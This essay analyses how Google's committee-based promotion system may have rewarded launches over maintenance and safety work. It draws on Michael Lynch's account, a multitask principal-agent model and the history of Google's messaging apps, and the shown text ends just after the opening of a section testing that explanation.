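# Google's launch-driven promotion culture and its effect on maintenance and safety work

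## How Google decided promotions before 2022

For many years, committees decided which Google engineers to promote. Each committee was a small group of senior staff from outside the candidate's team. They worked from a written file and had usually never worked with the candidate. The committees were part of Perf, the review system Google used until May 2022, when it moved to a manager-led system called GRAD. Critics, including former Google engineers, say Perf rewarded people for launching things but gave them little for maintaining what they had launched. They say this led to "promotion-driven development", in which engineers choose or shape their work to help their promotion case, and they blame it for products that Google launched, neglected and closed.

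Because the criticism is about incentives, much depends on who read which documents in a promotion case and what they were looking for. The criticism also applies beyond consumer products. Some staff at Google DeepMind, the laboratory through which Google builds advanced AI models, look for dangerous behaviour in a model or fix it before release. Their work can look much more like maintenance than a launch.

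### The job ladder

Every engineer at Google holds a level. New graduates usually start at L3. The next levels are L4, L5 (senior software engineer) and L6 (staff engineer), with more above. Each role has its own sequence of levels, according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) by Fergus Henderson, a Google engineer who became a manager there. Engineering and management are separate ladders, so a software engineer never has to manage people to be promoted. The higher levels do require leadership, but Henderson says that writing software that has a huge impact, or that very many other engineers use, is enough to meet that requirement.

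Google's engineering levels differ mostly in the size of the problems an engineer handles. Laszlo Bock, who ran People Operations, Google's personnel department, writes in *Work Rules!* (2015) that progress through the levels depends on a person's scope, impact and leadership. An L3 engineer typically works on tasks that somebody else has defined. An L5 engineer is expected to be responsible for a whole project, and an L6 engineer to handle problems that cross team boundaries. Michael Lynch, a developer who tried and failed to reach L5, writes in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* that he expected each further promotion to require a larger project and more partner teams. He says the common wisdom among his colleagues was that each step was far harder than the last.

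Pay rises with level. Henderson mentions salary in particular, and Google added yearly bonuses and stock awards based on performance. The link between level and pay was at issue in *Ellis v. Google*, a class action over sex discrimination. The plaintiffs alleged that Google kept women in levels and ladders with lower pay ceilings than those of men with similar experience, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. Google settled in 2022 for $118 million, which does not prove the allegation but does show how much money could depend on level.

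### From nomination to appeal

A promotion began with a nomination, by the manager or by the candidate. Bock writes that only people in engineering and product management could nominate themselves. Around 2010, Google noticed that men were doing so at higher rates than women. *Gender, promotions, and the stratosphere* (2022), a post by a former employee of Google Ventures, quotes Bock's account of the response. Alan Eustace, one of the heads of engineering, emailed his staff about two findings, that girls raise their hands less often in mathematics classes and that women offer fewer ideas in business meetings, and reminded everyone that it was time to apply. According to Bock, applications from women then soared, and women's promotion rate rose above men's. *Why women hold back* (Bohnet and Chilazi, 2025) adds that Google also sent managers a reminder about the effort. Bock's account, as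 quoted, includes no rates, and an email to a whole department is not a controlled experiment. Still, if a single reminder had that much effect, promotion depended partly on who was willing to nominate themselves.

The candidate then assembled the promotion packet. According to Lynch, it contained written recommendations from teammates, design documents the candidate had produced, and short essays arguing that the work merited promotion. Feedback from colleagues was an essential part of the packet. Ryan's *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process* says that in the ordinary Perf review, an employee named up to five peers, who commented under their own names on the employee's strengths, weaknesses and impact. Bock says the reviewers included people junior to the candidate.

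Bock reports that almost everyone who won promotion had some criticism in their packet, and that committees treated a packet without any as a warning sign. He says evidence of a serious problem, such as poorly organized or consistently buggy code, could ruin a case. Engineering quality therefore mattered, at least as a minimum requirement, but this doesn't show whether an engineer could win promotion by improving an existing system.

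Managers wrote an appraisal for the committee, but Lynch says they had no vote. They influenced promotions mainly through the work they assigned beforehand. Lynch's manager told him that he was already working at the senior level and only needed the right project to prove it to the committee.

The committee consisted of upper-level engineers and managers. Lynch says that they spent a day deciding among a handful of packets, and he guesses that they spent an hour on his. According to Bock, they compared nominees with written standards and with people Google had promoted in earlier years. Fifty-one per cent of nominees were promoted. Committees explained their refusals. Lynch's first committee said that he had not proven he could handle technical complexity, and that it could not see his impact on Google. Henderson mentions promotion appeals committees, which could review a result. Otherwise,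 a rejected candidate waited for a later round.

### Ratings were a separate matter

Perf also produced a performance rating, which outsiders often confuse with the promotion decision. By the end of Perf, the rating scale had five points: Needs Improvement, Consistently Meets Expectations, Exceeds Expectations, Strongly Exceeds Expectations and Superb. According to Ryan, employees assessed themselves every six months on shared values, execution, thought leadership and problem-solving. Their peers commented, and their manager wrote a review and gave a score.

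The manager did not have the final say on the score either. Bock describes calibration meetings in which five to ten managers of similar teams reviewed between fifty and a thousand employees and agreed on their ratings. The meetings were meant to stop lenient managers from inflating scores and to make managers justify their judgements to each other. But these managers were discussing people who worked for them, while the promotion committee did not know its candidates in this way.

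Until 2013, Google rated every employee each quarter on a 41-point scale, from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. The average was between 3.3 and 3.4, and Bock says that people who averaged 3.7 or more for a few quarters were often promoted. In late 2013, Google moved more than 6,200 employees, almost 15 per cent of the company, to a five-point scale. The frequency of reviews also changed. Bock writes of annual reviews each November, while Google, when announcing GRAD, said the old process had formal reviews and ratings twice a year.

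A high rating did not guarantee a promotion. In his last round, Lynch was rated Superb, which he says went to around 5 per cent of employees, but the committee turned him down because six months of senior-level work was too short a record. Ratings measured performance against the expectations of an employee's current job, whereas promotion, in Henderson's description, recognized performance at the next level. An engineer could therefore do superb L4 work for years without showing a committee any work at L5.

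Google's teams set objectives and key results (OKRs), measurable goals that they scored each quarter from 0.0 to 1.0 and normally published across the company. Henderson stresses that these scores did not feed directly into anyone's appraisal. A team might list the repair of an old system among its goals and score 1.0, but the engineer who did the repairs would still have to make the full case for promotion in a packet.

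### Why Google took the decision from managers

According to Bock, Google's managers could not decide alone whom to hire or fire, how to rate someone, what to pay, whom to promote, or when to launch a product. Peers, committees or independent teams made those decisions. Bock thinks that power over pay and careers invites abuse, even though managers are not bad people. He reasons that managers with fewer rewards and punishments to hand out are left with helping their teams.

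Bock also argued that managers get a distorted picture of their employees' work. According to Business Insider's *Google's HR boss explains why he thinks managers should have as little power as possible*, he told an audience that employees have a reason to be less than truthful with whoever controls their pay and promotion. They play up their successes and hide their failures, while colleagues see more of the real work.

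The remaining concern was consistency. If each manager promotes by their own standards, L5 means different things in Maps and Search. A committee can keep levels consistent across teams by comparing every candidate with the same written standards and with past promotions. Other firms have also adopted committees as they grew. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software Developer Promotions* describes a typical path from managers discussing their people in a meeting to formal packets and committees, and names Google and Uber as companies with the formal process. Google's promotion committees also resembled its hiring process. *Google Hiring Committee Stories* (2010) recounts that the company modelled engineering hiring on the way top universities appoint faculty, with a committee of engineers working from interviewers' written impressions and no hiring managers.

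These are good reasons. Having strangers decide prevents favouritism, but strangers cannot know that a candidate spent March rescuing a colleague's project unless the file records it, and the manager who does know has no vote. Bock's argument about honesty also applies to the packet. If employees polish the picture they show to a manager who sees them every week, they have at least as much reason to polish a packet for strangers.

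Google knew that reviewers could overlook important work they may not have seen. In a checklist on re:Work, the site where it publishes its personnel methods, it advises them to discuss such work to guard against availability bias (the tendency to give weight to whatever comes easily to mind). Reviewers can follow that advice when the manager is in the room, but a promotion committee had only the packet.

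The packets also took time. When Google dropped Perf in 2022, Krouse and Efrati reported that only 53 per cent of employees surveyed called the process "time well spent".

### Did promotion require a launch?

*Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, Google sometimes performed up to 70 launches a week. Most of these must have been small changes, such as a new button, that nobody would expect to earn an engineer a promotion to L6. Critics who complain about launches mean the release to users of a new product, a substantial feature or, in AI, a model.

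Maintenance keeps an existing system correct, documented, secure and usable after launch. According to the Google engineering book on the Abseil site, no software is perfect at first launch, and the only guarantee is that somebody will have to update it. The safety work relevant to Google DeepMind aims to find, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research (the study of how to make a system pursue what its developers intend), risk evaluations, mitigations, monitoring and review before release.

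Formally, promotion did not require a launch. Bock lists the standards as scope, impact and leadership, and Lynch's committee spoke of complexity and impact. Henderson's example of sufficient leadership, software that very many other engineers use, could describe an internal tool. These are insiders' summaries, not the text of the ladders, but they agree with each other. An engineer who made an old system twice as fast could in principle meet all of these standards. Google judged research scientists differently, on their research contributions, including publications.

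Proving impact to strangers was difficult, and launches made it easier for practical reasons that had little to do with a taste for novelty. Henderson explains that every user-visible change needed approvals for legal, privacy, security and reliability requirements, that an internal tool tracked these approvals, and that the process notified the appropriate people across the company whenever something significant went out. A launch therefore had a date, a written record and people who knew about it. After a serious outage, the people involved also had to write a post-mortem that quantified the damage, such as lost queries and lost revenue. But when an engineer prevented an outage, there was no record unless the engineer thought to write one. The impact of much safety work is similarly hard to prove, because the work often succeeds by preventing something from happening.

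Engineers also had room to act on the difference. Henderson, after more than ten years at the company, admits that he still does not fully understand how Google approves or cancels projects. Managers used their discretion, and in some teams engineers chose their own work. A team that replaced a working system may have been chasing promotions or just following ordinary Google practice. Henderson says that Google rewrites most of its software every few years, at great expense. He defends the practice on engineering grounds, saying that requirements change, old code gathers needless complexity, and a rewrite gives newer team members a sense of ownership.

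Two people with senior roles at Google thought that practice had drifted from the written standards. In a 2017 piece included in *Short Essays on Engineering Culture*, the engineer and executive Luiz Barroso and a colleague warned that too much emphasis on launches encourages teams to release products before they are ready and undermines continuous improvement. In Warp's *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, the former lead of Google Sheets says his engineers wanted to fix the small faults that users complained about, but they also wanted to be promoted, so the team gave priority to projects that would look better to a committee. Their evidence is about what people at Google celebrated and what engineers expected a committee to like, and neither man claims that a rule required engineers to put such work first.

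Bock comes closest to answering the critics with statistics. He writes that the odds of promotion were essentially the same whatever an engineer worked on, differing by a few percentage points in some years. But he compares product areas, each of which includes both launches and maintenance, so his figures don't show whether launches improved an engineer's odds more than maintenance did. The figures also cover only people who were nominated, which leaves out any engineer who spent the year on maintenance and didn't apply because their promotion packet seemed too thin.

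## The case of Michael Lynch and the criticism of promotion-driven work

Bock's statistics begin with the nomination, so they can't show how engineers chose their work before it. Michael Lynch, who left Google in February 2018 after four years, gives the most detailed account of that choice. He writes in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* that for his first two years he did whatever seemed best for his team and its code. After a committee denied him a promotion, he began to choose tasks by whether they would help him get one.

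### The pipeline and the first refusal

Lynch's main responsibility in those two years was an old data pipeline, a chain of programs that processes data and passes on the results. It had been in maintenance mode for years, but the load on it had grown, and it often crashed without warning or produced wrong output. Each failure took days to diagnose because nobody had documented the pipeline since its original design. Lynch fixed dozens of bugs and wrote automated tests so that they wouldn't return. He deleted thousands of lines of code that were dead or that modern libraries could replace, and documented how the pipeline worked so that his teammates could maintain it too.

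When Lynch assembled his promotion packet, he found that he couldn't prove any of this work had helped Google. The pipeline recorded few metrics, and those few made it look worse than before. The bug count had gone up because he was finding bugs that nobody had noticed. The number of failures had gone up because he had made the pipeline stop at anomalies, where previously it had silently passed the bad data along. He says that developers spent drastically less time on repairs, but nobody tracked developer time.

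Lynch's problem was partly a lack of numbers, but his repairs also made failures more likely to be noticed, which could raise the failure count even if the pipeline failed no more often. Someone who knew the pipeline would have understood this at once, but a committee member with a handful of packets to get through in a day would have had to take Lynch's word for it, even though Lynch's own figures suggested otherwise.

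Lynch had also put his projects on hold several times, for weeks or months, to help a teammate whose launch was at risk. He still thinks this was right for the team, but he expected a promotion committee to see it as evidence of the teammate's leadership and to conclude that his own work was unimportant enough for anyone to interrupt. This is his guess at how the committee read his file, and the committee's own reasons concerned complexity and impact. Better records of his repairs might have answered the complaint about impact, but they might not have helped with complexity, since a committee can know exactly what an engineer repaired and still consider it too easy for L5.

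Lynch's performance rating at about this time was Strongly Exceeds Expectations, so the people who worked closely with him evidently valued what he did. An engineer could earn an excellent rating largely for maintenance and still get no credit for it from a promotion committee.

### Working for the committee

After the refusal, Lynch at first decided to keep doing the same work but document it better. For example, his team was receiving a stream of false alarms by email. Earlier he would simply have fixed them, but now he knew to measure how often they arrived first, so that his next promotion packet could include a graph of the decline. This took some extra time, but it also benefited Google because the team would learn whether the fix had worked.

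His manager then gave him a project that seemed ideal for a promotion case. It used machine learning to automate a task that hundreds of people were doing by hand, and it required Lynch to lead a junior developer.

A few months later, Google stopped giving its employees holiday gifts. After listening to two colleagues argue about it, Lynch concluded that he was in a business relationship with the company and should stop doing work that served Google's interests at the expense of his own. From then on, he took on a task only if he thought it would help his case for promotion. He began to judge code by whether it would last until his promotion, rather than whether his team could maintain it for the next five years. He ignored bugs unless they threatened his project's launch, and got out of maintenance duties wherever he could. He went from interviewing one or two job candidates a week to interviewing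 none.

The lower standard for code is the most serious of these changes, because better records wouldn't correct it. A well-kept promotion packet could in principle show a committee that an engineer had repaired something, but the committee would make its decision long before new code became hard to maintain in its third year. Lynch doesn't report that anything he wrote in this period later broke, so the harm to Google is unknown. But his description of his own conduct is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe than his guesses about the committee.

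Management decisions then disrupted Lynch's strategy. After he had spent two months on the machine-learning project without releasing anything, his managers traded it to a sister team in India. In return, he received an undocumented system that ran on outdated infrastructure but was critical to a live service. He had to separate it from the sister team's code and move it to a new framework without interrupting the service or missing its performance targets. He thought this set his promotion back by several months. It was the third time in six months that his manager had reassigned him midway through a project, and each time the manager said the reason was a change in strategy or staffing, not Lynch's work.

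Six weeks before the end of the review period, management dissolved the team. Lynch applied for promotion anyway. He received a Superb rating but was refused for the second time. The committee agreed that he had clearly done senior-level work, though only for the past six months. His manager told him that another six months of the same would give him a strong chance. Lynch had been hearing such estimates for two years, and he resigned.

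The cancellations came after the first refusal, but they partly explain the second. Lynch complains that Google wouldn't judge his work until he completed a project, yet kept taking his projects away before he could. An engineer left on one project might have had a longer record to show, whatever the committee thought of maintenance. Lynch's team members at least kept their jobs when they lost their projects. Tsai (2025), in *Reflecting on 18 Years at Google*, quotes Ben Collins-Sussman, a co-founder of Google's Chicago office, who recalled after losing his own job that when priorities changed, the company used to move people carefully between projects rather than dismiss them.

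The second refusal also fits poorly with the simplest version of the criticism, that committees promoted people only for launches. The committee accepted six months of Lynch's work as senior-level, though he describes no launch in that period and spent some of it rescuing a neglected system. He believes the committee was responding to his new strategy of choosing tasks with it in mind, and he may be right. But his manager had also given him larger assignments than the old pipeline and a junior colleague to lead, so his account doesn't show how much of the committee's response was due to the strategy and how much to the harder work.

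### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how an employer can lose by rewarding good work. In the standard economic model, an employee had a single task, and the main drawback of paying for results was the risk to the employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

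In the two-task version, the employee puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that the employer can't. The effort costs the employee C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit of B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays a wage of α₁x + β. Here β is a fixed salary and α₁ is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. The employee adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost them as much as it pays. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so they do only as much of it as they would anyway.

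A great deal then depends on whether the tasks compete for effort. If work on one makes work on the other more costly, as when both must fit into the same week, the tasks are substitutes, and raising α₁ draws effort out of t₂. An employer who takes this into account should set the rate at

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's own marginal cost rises. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. The numerator is the value of a little more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the rate further when the employee dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ₁²). If the displaced work is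 valuable enough, α₁ is negative, and the employer would do best to penalize the measured task even though it is useful.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result when the employee cares only about their total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Such an employee will work on both tasks only if an extra hour on either earns the same. The employer can't pay for the unmeasured task, so an employer who wants both done can't pay extra for the measured one either. Their example is a home-building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. A bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all their effort into that and none into detail. With a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how they divide the hours they are willing to work anyway, so they can follow the homeowner's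 wishes. The fixed fee is better even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

The argument holds only if people are willing to do some work without extra reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they are, up to a limit, and Lynch's first two years at Google are a fair example.

A second application is closer to software. Employees often use the firm's equipment and may neglect its upkeep if they are paid by output, and changes in the equipment's value are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a firm that needs both output and upkeep should pay a fixed wage. A codebase is this kind of asset, with launches as the output. They also warn that people will neglect shared work if the firm rewards individual projects and can't tell who contributed what to the team. Lynch did this kind of work when he spent months helping with other people's launches.

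Promotion differs from the pay in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model fits piece rates and commissions best, over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A promotion is all or nothing, and a group of people decide on it by reading a file rather than applying a formula. Promotion also determines who will do the harder jobs, so if Google had copied the fixed fee by promoting people without regard to their work, it would have ended up with senior engineers who couldn't do what L5 or L6 required. Despite these differences, candidates still have a reason to favor launches over maintenance as long as they want promotion and believe that an hour on a launch will help them more than an hour on maintenance.

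### An invented example

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and divides them the same way every week of a review period. Each weekly hour on launches adds 2 percentage points to the chance of promotion, and each weekly hour on maintenance adds 0.2. The firm gains 1 unit of value from every launch hour. It gains 1.5 units from each of the first 10 maintenance hours in a week and nothing from any after that. These numbers are all invented.

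| Launch hours / maintenance hours | Chance of promotion | Chance if maintenance earns equal credit | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 0 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 30 / 10 | 62% | 80% | 45 |
| 20 / 20 | 44% | 80% | 35 |
| 0 / 40 | 8% | 80% | 15 |

The firm does best when the engineer spends 10 hours on maintenance. Each of those hours earns the engineer 1.8 fewer points than an hour on launches, or 18 fewer in total, so someone who cares only about promotion will spend the whole week on launches, and the firm will lose 5 units. Nobody in the example is lazy or dishonest, and the committee is right that launches are valuable. But it gives maintenance a tenth of the credit it gives launches, though the first 10 hours of maintenance are worth 50% more to the firm than the same time spent on launches.

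If the committee gave both kinds of work 2 points an hour, the engineer would have an 80 per cent chance of promotion however the 40 hours were divided, and could follow a manager's request for a 30/10 split without reducing that chance. But an engineer who enjoyed maintenance could spend all 40 hours on it, and the firm would gain only 15 units. If the committee gave more credit for maintenance than for launches, an ambitious engineer would also spend all 40 hours on maintenance. Under either rule, somebody who knows how much maintenance the system needs still has to direct the work.

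Rewarding repairs can also lead to more failures that need repair. Kravcenko (2022) joked in *Promotion-based development* that if managers celebrate heroic bug-fixing, systems will start to fail at every release so that someone can come to the rescue. The maintenance in this example is real, so a committee reading a promotion packet would have to judge whether the candidate had prevented problems or had let them build up and then fixed them.

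Weakening the reward helps only if engineers have some other reason to do maintenance, such as pride or a manager's request. Giving up 18 percentage points of the chance of promotion costs an engineer $9,000 on average if promotion is worth $50,000 to them, and $1,800 if it is worth $10,000. An engineer who cares only about promotion will spend all 40 hours on launches in both cases. One who would give up $5,000 to leave the system in good order will do maintenance only in the second case. The example leaves out that people who work mainly for promotion may work less when the reward is weaker.

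Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the remaining tasks for weak ones. If four engineers have a system each and spend 30 hours a week on launches and 10 on maintenance, the firm gains 180 units. It gains the same if three of them work only on launches and the fourth spends 10 hours maintaining each of the four systems. Under the original credits, though, the fourth engineer has an 8 per cent chance of promotion, while the others have an 80 per cent chance. Unless the firm judges the fourth engineer by a different standard, anyone ambitious will refuse that job.

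### The phrase "promo-driven development"

Lynch wrote of optimizing for promotion, but didn't use the phrase "promo-driven development". His essay spread quickly. By 2 March 2018, *Working at Google* (Tsai, 2018) had quoted its passages about the pipeline and the lower standard for code, and linked to two older essays on incentive pay, *The Econ 101 Management Method* (2006) and *Sins of Commissions* (2008). At that point, readers could discuss the problem as another example of badly designed rewards, without a special name for it.

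It is unclear who coined the name. It looks like a play on "test-driven development", a method in which programmers write a test before the code it checks. There are several variants. Kravcenko came across "promotion-based development" in June 2022 while drafting a career ladder for his engineers, and said he had never heard it before. Warp wrote of promotion-oriented cultures in its essay on Google's incentives. The phrase was therefore in use by the time Google dropped Perf, but not everyone in the industry knew it.

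Writers use the term "Promotion Driven Development" for more than one complaint. The Pragmatic Engineer uses it to help explain why large technology companies build so many of their own tools, and why Google has produced a long series of chat products. Buying a suitable tool from a vendor solves the problem, but reviewers would call the work trivial, whereas an engineer who finds unusual cases the tool can't handle can justify a large and complex project. A former Google employee quoted by Tsai similarly complained that Google promoted people for solving hard problems rather than useful ones.

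This differs from what happened to Lynch's pipeline figures. Lynch thought that committees couldn't see the value of maintenance. If the former employee is right, they could see its value but didn't think the work was difficult enough, so better records wouldn't help. Better metrics or a manager's testimony might address Lynch's complaint, but addressing the former employee's would require Google to change what it meant by senior-level work. Lynch's first committee gave him both reasons, so his case fits either complaint.

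### Bardin, Seshadri and Hickson

Three later critics often appear beside Lynch, but promotion plays a much smaller part in what they wrote.

Noam Bardin was chief executive of Waze, the navigation app that Google bought in 2013 for about $1 billion. He left in early 2021 and published his reasons that February. *Waze CEO on his decision to leave Google* (Vidal, 2021) quotes him at length. Bardin said it was almost impossible to fire someone for mediocre work, that staff put yoga lessons and personal days before urgent business, and that he spent too much time with lawyers. He used to ask himself at the end of each day what he had done for Waze's users, and he wrote that to succeed in a large technology company, you must be happy to answer "not much but I got promoted".

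Bardin complained that because Google's share price kept rising, employees grew richer however they or their product performed, and he wanted to tie their shares to a product metric. He didn't say that engineers neglected maintenance to pursue launches, and his complaint about pay is almost the opposite of that criticism. Kent Beck went through Bardin's complaints in *Follow the Incentives* and replied that people at a large company behave differently because their incentives are different. He warned that paying people by narrow product metrics leads to perverse results. The multitask model supports this warning. If Waze had rewarded its engineers for growth in users, for example, they would have had a reason to neglect anything that didn't raise that number, including maintaining the code.

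Praveen Seshadri joined Google in 2020, when it bought his company AppSheet, and left in January 2023 after the three years he had to stay. He blamed Google's decline on four cultural problems: no mission, no urgency, delusions of exceptionalism and mismanagement (Taylor, 2023, *Google is mismanaged and has ‘delusions of exceptionalism’*). He said advertising revenue had hidden these problems. He compared employees to mice in a maze of approvals, launch processes and performance reviews, with promotions among the pieces of cheese that keep them there.

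Seshadri therefore agreed that promotion shaped behaviour, but he thought it taught people not to rock the boat. *Former Googler pulls back the curtain on a bureaucratic 'maze'* (Mollman, 2023) reports his view that Google treated every launch and every changed line of code as a risk, that it added many reviews in response, and that disagreeing with a superior was a career risk. If Google mainly rewarded caution, it should have launched too little, but critics of promotion-driven development say it launched too much. Both could be true in different parts of a company that size, but Seshadri's essay isn't independent support for Lynch's complaint. Bardin has since sounded more like Seshadri, saying in an interview (Aleph's *Noam Bardin*) that Google was seeing the outcome of "not rocking the boat".

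Ian Hickson left Google in 2023 after 18 years, having last worked on Flutter, its toolkit for building apps. He wrote that decisions there had once been made to benefit users, later to benefit Google, and finally to benefit "whoever was making the decision". That description would fit an engineer who picks a project for their promotion packet, but also an executive protecting a budget. In the passages Tsai quotes, Hickson mentions layoffs, secrecy and the lack of a clear vision, but not promotion. In those quoted by Daring Fireball's *Ian Hickson* (2023), he blames the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a growing layer of inept middle managers, and says it isn't too late to repair the company.

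Hickson and Seshadri both left Google after GRAD replaced Perf in May 2022, so the old kind of promotion committee was not causing what they saw in their final months.

### Who writes about leaving

All four of these critics wrote as they left Google or soon after. An engineer who won promotion by looking after an old system had no particular reason to publish an essay about it, and Bock's figures suggest that about half of all nominees were promoted. Google had about 150,000 employees in 2021, so it could have produced many bitter farewell essays each year even if most of its staff were content. Bardin and Seshadri had also run their own companies before Google bought them, and they were comparing Google with a start-up. Of the four, only Lynch gives a first-hand account of promotion packets and refusals.

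Other people left on good terms. *Leaving Google* (2021) describes a 17-year career there, longer than that of all but about 300 employees at the time, and recommends the company to anyone who likes to work quietly on interesting problems and can find the right part of it. Domenic, who worked on web standards in the Chrome team for 11 years, said he was always free to choose his own projects and could work independently from New York as an L4.

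These accounts are also a selected sample, and the writer of the first never worried much about career growth. In the invented example, an engineer who doesn't want promotion loses nothing by spending 10 hours a week on maintenance, so the model allows for many contented engineers of this kind. Their accounts are instead evidence against the broader criticism, which Seshadri comes close to making, that Google's system trained its employees out of wanting to do worthwhile work.

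## Google's succession of messaging apps

Lynch's refusals happened in private, but Google launched and closed its messaging apps in public, so the record can be compared with what critics of promotion-driven development would expect. Gizmodo's *Google's Long History of Messaging App Rebrands, Pivots, and Retirements* counts more than a dozen messengers in about fifteen years. These are the main ones:

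| App | First appeared | Main use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Talk | 2005 | Chat between Gmail users | Gave way to Hangouts, 2013–2017 |
| Google+ Messenger (at first Huddle) | 2011 | Group chat on Google+ | Merged into Hangouts, 2013 |
| Hangouts | 2011 on Google+, 2013 as a separate app | Text and video | Gave way to Chat and Meet, closed 2022 |
| Messages (at first Messenger) | 2014 | Text messages on Android phones | Still running |
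| Duo | 2016 | Video calls | Merged with Meet, 2022 |
| Allo | 2016 | Text chat with a virtual assistant | Closed March 2019 |
| Chat (at first Hangouts Chat) | 2017 | Text chat for teams | Still running, now also for consumers |
| Meet (at first Hangouts Meet) | 2017 | Video meetings | Still running, now also for consumers |

### From Google Talk to Hangouts

Google Talk used XMPP, an open protocol, so people could connect to it through chat programs Google hadn't written. It also supported federation, which let Talk users exchange messages with people on other companies' services, much as people with different email providers can write to each other.

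Google+, the social network Google launched in 2011, added Huddle for group text chat and Hangouts for group video calls. According to Engadget's *Why Google can't stop making messaging apps* (2016), Huddle became Google+ Messenger, which did the same things as Talk, while Hangouts gained telephone calls and began to compete with Google Voice, the company's phone service.

Google tried to consolidate its messaging apps on 15 May 2013 by releasing Hangouts as a separate app for Android, iPhones and the web. It replaced Talk, Google+ Messenger and the older Hangouts. MacRumors' *Google Unifies Cross-Platform Messaging Services With 'Hangouts'* (2013) quotes Google's launch text, which described the app as combining text, photos and live video on phones and computers. The Next Web's *Google launches Hangouts, a new unified, cross-platform messaging service* (2013) also listed Google Voice among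 the services Hangouts would replace, but Google Voice outlived Hangouts.

Talk users who moved to Hangouts lost much of the old service's openness. The digital-rights group EFF objected that Google was leading people towards a world where the only practical choices were proprietary chat programs and protocols. It pointed out that Google had committed to open communication in its documentation for Talk.

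The move from Talk to Hangouts took four years. Google announced in *Updates in G Suite to streamline Hangouts and Gmail* (2017) that it would switch the remaining Talk users in Gmail to Hangouts after 26 June 2017 and end federation on that date. Other chat programs would still work with Hangouts, but only for conversations between two people. Google's reason was that Hangouts had improved on Talk, for example by adding group video calls.

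### Allo and Duo

In May 2016, Google announced two more apps, Allo for text and Duo for video. Duo came out that summer and Allo in September. Search Engine Journal's *Google Won't Kill Hangouts After Launch of Allo* reported that neither app officially replaced Hangouts, which Google said it would keep working on. A Google representative told The Ringer (2016) that Hangouts was for people at work and in groups, whereas Allo and Duo would each do one thing, and only on phones.

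Nick Fox, who ran Google's communications products, told Fortune (2016) that separating text from video would "allow them both to be great apps". Google had given almost the opposite reason for Hangouts three years earlier. Fox also expected people to choose Allo for personal conversations because of its focus on phones and its consumer features. Allo users signed up with a phone number and didn't need a Google account.

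From 22 May 2017, Google removed support for ordinary text messages (SMS) from Hangouts on Android and told most affected users to choose another app for them. Google said it wanted its Messages app, then called Android Messages, to be the main place for texts. Anyone who had kept chats and texts together in Hangouts now needed two apps.

Allo lasted a little longer. Google paused work on it in April 2018, about nineteen months after its release, and moved the resources to Rich Communication Services (RCS), a standard that phone carriers and manufacturers were adopting as the successor to SMS. RCS adds read receipts, group chat and high-resolution photos to ordinary texting. VentureBeat (2018) declared Allo dead and said very few people were using it. Anil Sabharwal, the new head of the communications team, said that Google was "continuing to support the product", according to NDTV.

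That December, Google announced that Allo would stop working after March 2019. Klainer (2018), in *The latest on Messages, Allo, Duo and Hangouts*, gave the "continued momentum" of Messages as the reason. More than 175 million people were using Messages each month, and Google had already copied some of Allo's popular features into it, including suggested replies and a desktop version. Allo users could export their old conversations before the closure. But Messages ran only on Android phones, so it couldn't replace Allo for iPhone users. Allo's incognito mode had also offered end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company running the service from reading messages, while RCS chats in Messages didn't have this in 2018.

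### Chat, Meet and Messages

Google had meanwhile announced a third pair of apps, Hangouts Chat and Hangouts Meet, in March 2017. It described them as an evolution of Hangouts to help teams work together, and at first offered them only to paying business customers. On 30 November 2018, *Google to Shut Down Consumer Version of Hangouts Messaging App, Report Says* (Gillespie, 2018) covered a report that Hangouts would close for consumers. Five days later, Klainer wrote that Google would offer Chat and Meet to existing Hangouts users "at some point" and would fully support Hangouts until then.

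Google closed Hangouts in 2022, more than three years after closing Allo. Hangouts users had to replace one app for text and video with two. This seemed at odds with Klainer's promise of "a simpler and more unified communications experience", although Google was also trying to reduce its total number of apps. The names added to the confusion, because for a time Google used "Chat" both for the business app and as a label for RCS inside Android Messages. Android Authority's *Chat is Google's big answer to Android's messaging problem* (2018) noted in an update that Google had to explain that the second was not a totally new effort.

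In 2022, Google merged Duo and Meet under the Meet name so people could use one service for casual calls and scheduled meetings. Duo users lost a familiar name and a simpler app, but could still call people by phone number.

As of late 2026, Google's main messaging products are Chat, Meet and Messages. All three are at least nine years old, and Google is still developing them. Fortune (2025) profiled the executive behind real-time translation in Meet. In February 2026, Google and Apple announced that they were testing encrypted RCS messages between Android phones and iPhones, according to a headline collected by the security engineer Alec Muffett.

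### Testing the promotion explanation

If people at Google started these apps largely to win promotion, one would expect the company to have built new apps when it could have repaired old ones. One would also expect the people in charge to have left soon after each launch, and separate teams to have built overlapping apps.

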